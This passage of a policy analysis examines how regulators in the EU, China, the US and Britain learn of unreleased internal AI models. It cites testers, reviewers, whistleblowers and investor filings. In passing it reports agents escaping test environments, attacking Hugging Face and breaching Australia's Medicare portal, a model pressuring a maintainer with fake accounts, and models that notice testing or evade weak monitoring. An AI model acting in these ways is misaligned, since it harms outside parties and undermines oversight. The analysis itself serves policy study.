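Under another part of the guidelines, which may matter more in practice, the Commission treats everything a developer makes from one main training run as the same model, from the start of that run onward. In the Commission's view, a helpful-only version of a model on sale in Europe is therefore the same model as the one on sale, and the developer's duty to assess and reduce risks applies to it as well. The second research model in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident belonged to the Astra family. If it came from the same main run as GPT-6 Astra, the two are legally one model. OpenAI has not published enough about Internal Model 1 to apply this test.

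A developer might still argue that an internal model is exempt as scientific research. Pistillo thinks this would rarely work, because research must be the model's only purpose and the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. He bases the distinction on EU chemicals law, which regulates controlled laboratory experiments using less than a tonne of a substance a year more lightly than work on scaling up production. By his analogy, training a small model to deceive people in order to study deception would be scientific research, but using a model to speed up the training of commercial products would not.

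The comparison is helpful, but a court does not have to follow it. Pistillo acknowledges that EU data protection law defines scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, and a company would surely cite that definition instead. Even so, the company would struggle to show that a general-purpose model had only one purpose if staff used it for mathematics one week and for product code the next.

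### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta declined to sign. Meta has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way, and the Commission has warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

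For models with systemic risk, signatories promise to:

- assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development;
- continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable;
- examine whether it could automate AI research;
- report serious incidents at any stage.

The word "using" means that a signatory should not run a covered model, even for its own staff, if the risks are too high. But each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk. The Code also applies only to models that the Act already covers, so it cannot settle whether the Act covers an internal model.

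Signatories must give the Commission a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or check other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. Officials might therefore learn of an internal model from the report on a public one. Kwon and Casper point out that for a model that never reaches the market, officials would mainly have the company's general safety framework, which describes its procedures and not the abilities of any particular model.

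### The AI Office's powers and how it has used them

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. In spring 2026, before it could enforce them, the Commission still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview after four or five meetings with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A spokesperson would not say whether the Commission had formally asked for access.

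The Commission can now demand information, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce risks or recall a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are for enforcing the Act's rules on models, so a developer could challenge their use on a model it believes the Act does not cover.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect in late July, gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model, including systems it uses itself. For these systems, officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to the system. The amendment did not change the research exclusions or the notification duty.

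The power to enter buildings appears to let inspectors examine internal deployment, but they may have few rules to enforce there. Most of the Act's duties on systems apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, and the amendment postponed those duties until December 2027 or later. An internal programming agent would probably not be high-risk. The power also applies only within the EU, and the largest developers keep most of their research staff in the United States.

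The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on the market. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab48 says those companies' replies were about safety, but Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably more reliable.

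On November 6 the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents to the office, as the Act requires, but the office lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Officials had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

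This is the closest the office is publicly known to have come to using its powers on an unreleased model. The incidents include the attack on Hugging Face, most of which Internal Model 1 carried out, so OpenAI would have to discuss that model to answer fully. The office is not publicly known to have tested an unreleased model or fined a developer over one. Virkkunen said that formal investigations were possible.

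Her remarks also add to what is known about OpenAI's contacts with governments, though she did not say which incidents it had reported or when. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider than California's in one respect. The Commission takes it to include serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model or the infrastructure it runs on, even if nobody is hurt. The incident of July 5, when agents took over one of OpenAI's own services, arguably fits that description better than the attack on Hugging Face does.

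### Three gaps, and a research model on US servers

Kwon and Casper published their analysis in January 2026, before any of this enforcement. They compared the text of the EU Act and its Code with the California and New York laws and a bill in the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. In each they looked for ways that an internal system could escape oversight, and they found three gaps:

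- **Unclear scope.** The rules do not settle when research turns into regulated use.
- **Assessment at fixed points.** Companies can retrain an internal system, connect it to new tools or copy it at any time, while many rules assume a finished product.
- **Lack of information.** Regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist.

The study is a close reading of legal texts, so it cannot show how companies behave. Its account of the EU Act's scope relies heavily on Pistillo, so the two should not count as independent support for the same view.

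The earlier example of a research model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations shows how the gaps combine. Suppose a US developer trains the model in the United States, runs it only on servers there and never sells it. Its training compute is 20 times the EU threshold, but whether the Act applies depends on other facts.

| What else the developer does | Does the Act cover the model? | Why |
|---|---|---|
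| Lets only US staff use it, and nothing it produces reaches the EU | No | There is no supply or use in the EU |
| Gives researchers in a Paris office access through an internal tool | Arguably | This may be "own use in the Union" |
| Sends the model's findings to the Paris office, which uses them | Unclear | The Act covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but does not extend this to models |
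| Uses it to help train a different model that it sells in Europe | Unclear | This may be an "essential" internal process |
| Sells another version from the same main training run in Europe | Yes, in the Commission's view | The two versions count as one model |

The location of the servers has very little effect on the model's legal position. A manager could change that position by giving one engineer in Paris a login, and nobody outside the company would see it happen.

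The gap in assessment is narrower in the EU than in the United States. Signatories of the Code must reassess a covered model both on fixed dates and after important changes, such as access to new tools. But the company decides whether a change is important. If it gave the research model slightly more training and a few more permissions each week, it could treat every step as minor even though the total change was large. The Code would also not apply if only US staff used the model.

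Lack of information is the most serious gap here. If the company sells other models in Europe, the AI Office at least has a contact and might ask a general question about internal models, which the company could decline to answer. If it sells nothing there, officials have no reason to write to it. Virkkunen's comments in November support Kwon and Casper on this point, and she added that companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

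Kwon and Casper suggest basing legal duties on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or lets it reach sensitive infrastructure. Alternatively, the duties could begin once a company uses more than a set amount of computation to run a model. This threshold would be easier to check than a test of what the system does, which would depend on the company's own account, but it would follow the danger less closely. Neither approach would bring the model in the first row under EU law, because that model has no connection with Europe. On ordinary principles of jurisdiction, the EU has a weak claim to regulate it, although the model could do damage in Europe if it were stolen or escaped.

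### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, are much clearer. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 expressly exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The measures have no compute threshold and no equivalent of the EU's "own use".

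Before launching a service that could sway public opinion or mobilize people, a company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can therefore learn about a model before the public does, but only when the company is preparing a launch. A Chinese developer could train the research model in the example and give it to thousands of employees without having to report it to the regulator under these measures.

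Since September 2025, online services in China have had to label AI-generated content, but this requirement does not affect a model that only staff use. China's revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks and strengthening supervision, but does not itself create a duty to report internal models.

China's rules on research ethics go further. Its trial measures for ethics review in science and technology, which took effect in December 2023, apply to research whether or not it leads to a product. Certain projects need a second review by outside experts, and the institution must register them on a national platform within 30 days of approval. These projects include algorithmic models that can mobilize public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that carry safety or health risks.

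A powerful language model could arguably fall into the first of these categories while still in the laboratory. Chinese officials would then have a record of a model that the 2023 generative AI measures do not cover. But the category depends on a model's influence over the public, not on its general ability or training computation, so a developer could reasonably conclude that a model built to write code for its own engineers does not belong on the list.

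## Testers, employees and financial filings as sources for regulators

Officials can learn of a model even when no law requires its developer to report it. The developer may let government testers try the model, an employee may come forward, or the company may have to describe its risks to investors. Private companies control most of these sources.

| Source | What officials could learn | Who controls it |
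|---|---|---|
| Government testers | What a model can do and how well its safeguards work | The developer and, for foreign testers, increasingly the White House |
| Private reviewers | Whether internal evidence supports a developer's safety claims | The developer, which grants access and may redact the results |
| Employees | Almost anything, including that a model exists | The employee, within limits set by contracts and the law |
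| Share-offering documents | Business risks, spending and large contracts | The developer, under securities law |
| Computing records | How much training is possible | Chip sellers, data center owners and their customers |
| Notices of incidents | What a model did to someone outside the company | The developer, unless the victim notices first |

### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, routinely tests advanced models before their release, but only with developers' consent. These tests can reveal behavior that matters beyond the test itself. In July 2026 AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026). AISI had left internet access on and the model's cyber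 safeguards off. It says no harm resulted, but government testers evidently need precautions too.

AISI did not get to test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before Anthropic released it on September 1 to approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. In a milder account to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

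Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all came out on September 22. Neither company answered ITPro's questions. A senior US official described the request as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is true, AISI presumably received Astra only after American testers had finished testing it.

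It is less certain that the policy explains the case of Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* treats the model as an example of Anthropic following the request, but the only reason Anthropic gave was that the model was limited to a set of US organizations.

The White House wants time to secure American systems before foreign partners get a model that could be used to attack them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for letting selected partners use Mythos Preview first. But if AISI gets a model only after its launch, the British government and the public lose an early source of information about it. AISI publishes much of what it finds, and its evaluation was the best independent evidence on Mythos Preview. The administration has not published the framework for the US review.

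Government testing also usually follows a company's launch schedule. OpenAI was not preparing to launch its Internal Model 1, and there is no public sign that any government tested the model before it attacked Hugging Face.

### What METR learned from private documents

A private reviewer can sometimes see more than a government tester, because the reviewer may get internal documents as well as a model. Anthropic published one version of its August 2026 risk report and shared a fuller one with METR. Both covered the company's models as of July 15. The most capable was "Model 2", an internal-only model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

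Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that these models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

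After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had only the public report would have judged the monitoring too favorably. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing.

In November METR published a second review, which covered the section on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report said that AI made this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used one of the private indicators to calculate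 that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

The public statement was accurate, but "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR carried out this review as part of a larger assessment of Anthropic's research in October, for which the company shared the private report and extensive other non-public data. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. From public models alone, one could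 argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but adding the recent internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Officials who track only released products may therefore underestimate how fast the technology is moving.

They would have trouble checking this, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, so a regulator with the power to demand documents would at least know what to ask for. The evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were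 quite uncertain how to combine it.

If METR had to judge a model that nobody outside its developer could use, it would lack the evidence from public use that it relied on in an earlier review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because Opus 4.6 had since been on sale, METR had tested it, and nobody had reported that it could automate an important field of research.

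Some reviews cover several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the four companies volunteered, and a company with more to hide could decline to take part.

### Employees and the agreements they sign

An employee can reveal a model that no tester has seen, but for years OpenAI gave departing staff a strong reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company's exit agreements banned former employees from ever criticizing it or mentioning the ban. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

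Within days of the report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision on shares and that OpenAI had never used it. The company then told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

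Since OpenAI withdrew its non-disparagement terms, former employees can criticize the company without risking their shares. They must still keep its trade secrets, so a former employee who tells a reporter the size of an unreleased model may be breaking a contract.

That may be why recent critics have talked more about how companies behave than about particular models. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the system card for Astra, resigned in October 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reports that Robinson argued in an essay that the companies were not nearly careful enough, and that new rules would achieve little unless their culture changed. Robinson's account is useful to officials mainly because it identifies a witness who should know what the company decided to leave out of its safety reports.

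The employees who warned Axios in November about unreleased models stayed anonymous, so officials had little to follow up. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Few of them are likely to testify unless they know the law protects them.

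California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on what it is doing about the report.

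A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This leaves out many people who might be the first to know about a secret model, such as an engineer who schedules training runs or an outside contractor who labels data. The protection applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people within the company, but not to journalists. It also doesn't cover an employee who reveals only that a model exists, because the report must concern a danger or a violation.

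California's general whistleblower law fills part of this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government. It would probably protect an engineer who reported that the company had given the state a false account of its internal models. It would not protect an engineer who reported something dangerous but legal, and SB 53 leaves much dangerous conduct legal. SB 53's own whistleblower protection also covers models below the compute threshold, although its reporting duties do not.

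The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and neither chamber had passed it by the end of that year. As introduced, the bill covers employees and contractors in any role. It protects reports of violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger from developing, deploying or using AI. Because the bill covers development, it would protect reports about such dangers from a model still in training. It would also stop companies from using employment agreements to make people give up these rights.

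Even under a strong law, officials would have to wait for someone to come forward. The employees who know most about a research model may be few, well paid and convinced that the work is safe. If only a few people use the model, the company could easily guess who reported it.

### What Anthropic told investors

To sell shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the SEC. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on June 1, 2026, eight days before it released Claude Fable 5. Reuters saw a version in September, and Anthropic filed publicly on October 26. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages were about risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

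Several of the warnings concern models before release. Anthropic wrote in the draft that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training, which may go unnoticed until after deployment. It also wrote that a model may realize it is being tested, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

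Anthropic told investors that it relies on its own models to help build new ones. It said an existing model could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate" in its successors, and new models might arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, having AI improve AI is nonetheless the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

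Anthropic warned that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an earlier example of how this could happen. That month, the technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that there was definitely regulatory risk.

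These warnings describe kinds of risk, but press accounts of the filing mention no list of unreleased models, no results of tests on them and no count of the employees who use them. The draft filing also did not say how much Anthropic spends on safety research, although the company had disclosed elsewhere that about 6% of its computing for AI research went to safety in one week of July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

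Companies list every risk they can think of, partly because a shareholder who was warned of a problem has a weaker case when suing over it, so the length of a risk section is not good evidence of danger. Still, Anthropic's was long, taking up about 80 of the draft's 261 main pages, or 31%. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had used 38 of 277, or 14%.

### Why investors and the public need different facts

The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is "material" under securities law if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. In 1988 it added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on weighing its probability against its likely size, in light of the company's activities as a whole.

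Suppose an unreleased model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage to other people, and the developer would end up paying a tenth of that in lawsuits. The expected costs are:

public: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

shareholders: 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

For a company worth $1 trillion, $10 million is 0.001% of its value, so a risk that a safety regulator would take very seriously can be too small for an investor to care about. A given risk is more likely to count as immaterial at a larger company. Courts don't apply a fixed percentage, however, and a disaster large enough to destroy the company would certainly matter to shareholders.

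The test can also lead companies to disclose facts unrelated to safety. If a company had built its sales forecast on a new flagship model and then dropped it, investors would want to know, even if the model was harmless. But the company might not have to disclose a dangerous research model that was never meant to earn money. Nor does a listed company have to announce every important fact as soon as it happens. Meta had been listed for more than a decade when it dropped Llama 4 Behemoth, and the public learned of the decision from newspaper reports citing unnamed sources.

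One SEC rule could force a company to reveal an unreleased model quickly. Since 2023, listed companies have had to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. If someone stole the weights of a valuable internal model, the company might have to disclose the theft. But the rule concerns attacks on a company's own systems and data, so it would not clearly cover an AI agent that broke into someone else's systems.

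Investors may come to care more about unreleased models. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time on the morning Axios published the employees' warnings, according to IBTimes UK, although other news could explain the fall. If share prices started to react to such reports, companies would find it harder to argue that the reported facts were immaterial.

### Computing contracts

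The S-1 is more precise about computing. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion under agreements with SpaceX's AI business that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The SpaceX agreements come to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Suppliers can disclose such contracts too. *Anthropic's S-1*, an article published by the investment site Augment before Anthropic's filing became public, notes that SpaceX's filing had disclosed an earlier version of their deal, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month.

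An official could turn the monthly payment into a rough amount of computation. Assume a price of $4 for one chip for one hour, and the 390 trillion operations per second that Meta reported for each of Behemoth's chips:

$3.1 billion ÷ $4 ≈ 775 million chip-hours

775 million × 3,600 seconds × (390 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^27 operations a month

That is about 11 times the compute threshold in SB 53 every month from one supplier. The price is a guess and newer chips are faster, but even if the estimate is far off, Anthropic could train a model above the threshold many times a year.

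The contract does not show whether it has done so, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, run thousands of small experiments or train a single large model. Records of chip sales and electricity use have the same limitation. An official can use them to decide which companies to ask, but only the developer's own records, or possibly the data center's, would show what the developer trained.

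### When notice comes late

Officials sometimes learn of a problem because a model has attacked one of their own systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

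The breach happened in June and the notice came in September, so the delay was at least two months. During that time the Australian government could not check for itself what the agent had reached, close the weakness or warn anyone affected. Hugging Face was in a better position a month later because it detected its own intruder.

A long delay can mean that a company was slow to notice an incident or slow to report it. Legal deadlines help only with slow reporting, because they usually start when the company discovers the incident.

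Anthropic took months to discover one case in which Claude had broken into real systems. In July it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three such cases, but the search missed some records. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed it on September 9, about eight months after it happened. In all four cases, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

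METR's review therefore helped uncover an incident before METR had read the records. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This result is reassuring, but it depends on one Claude model recognizing misconduct by another, and no outsider has repeated the search.
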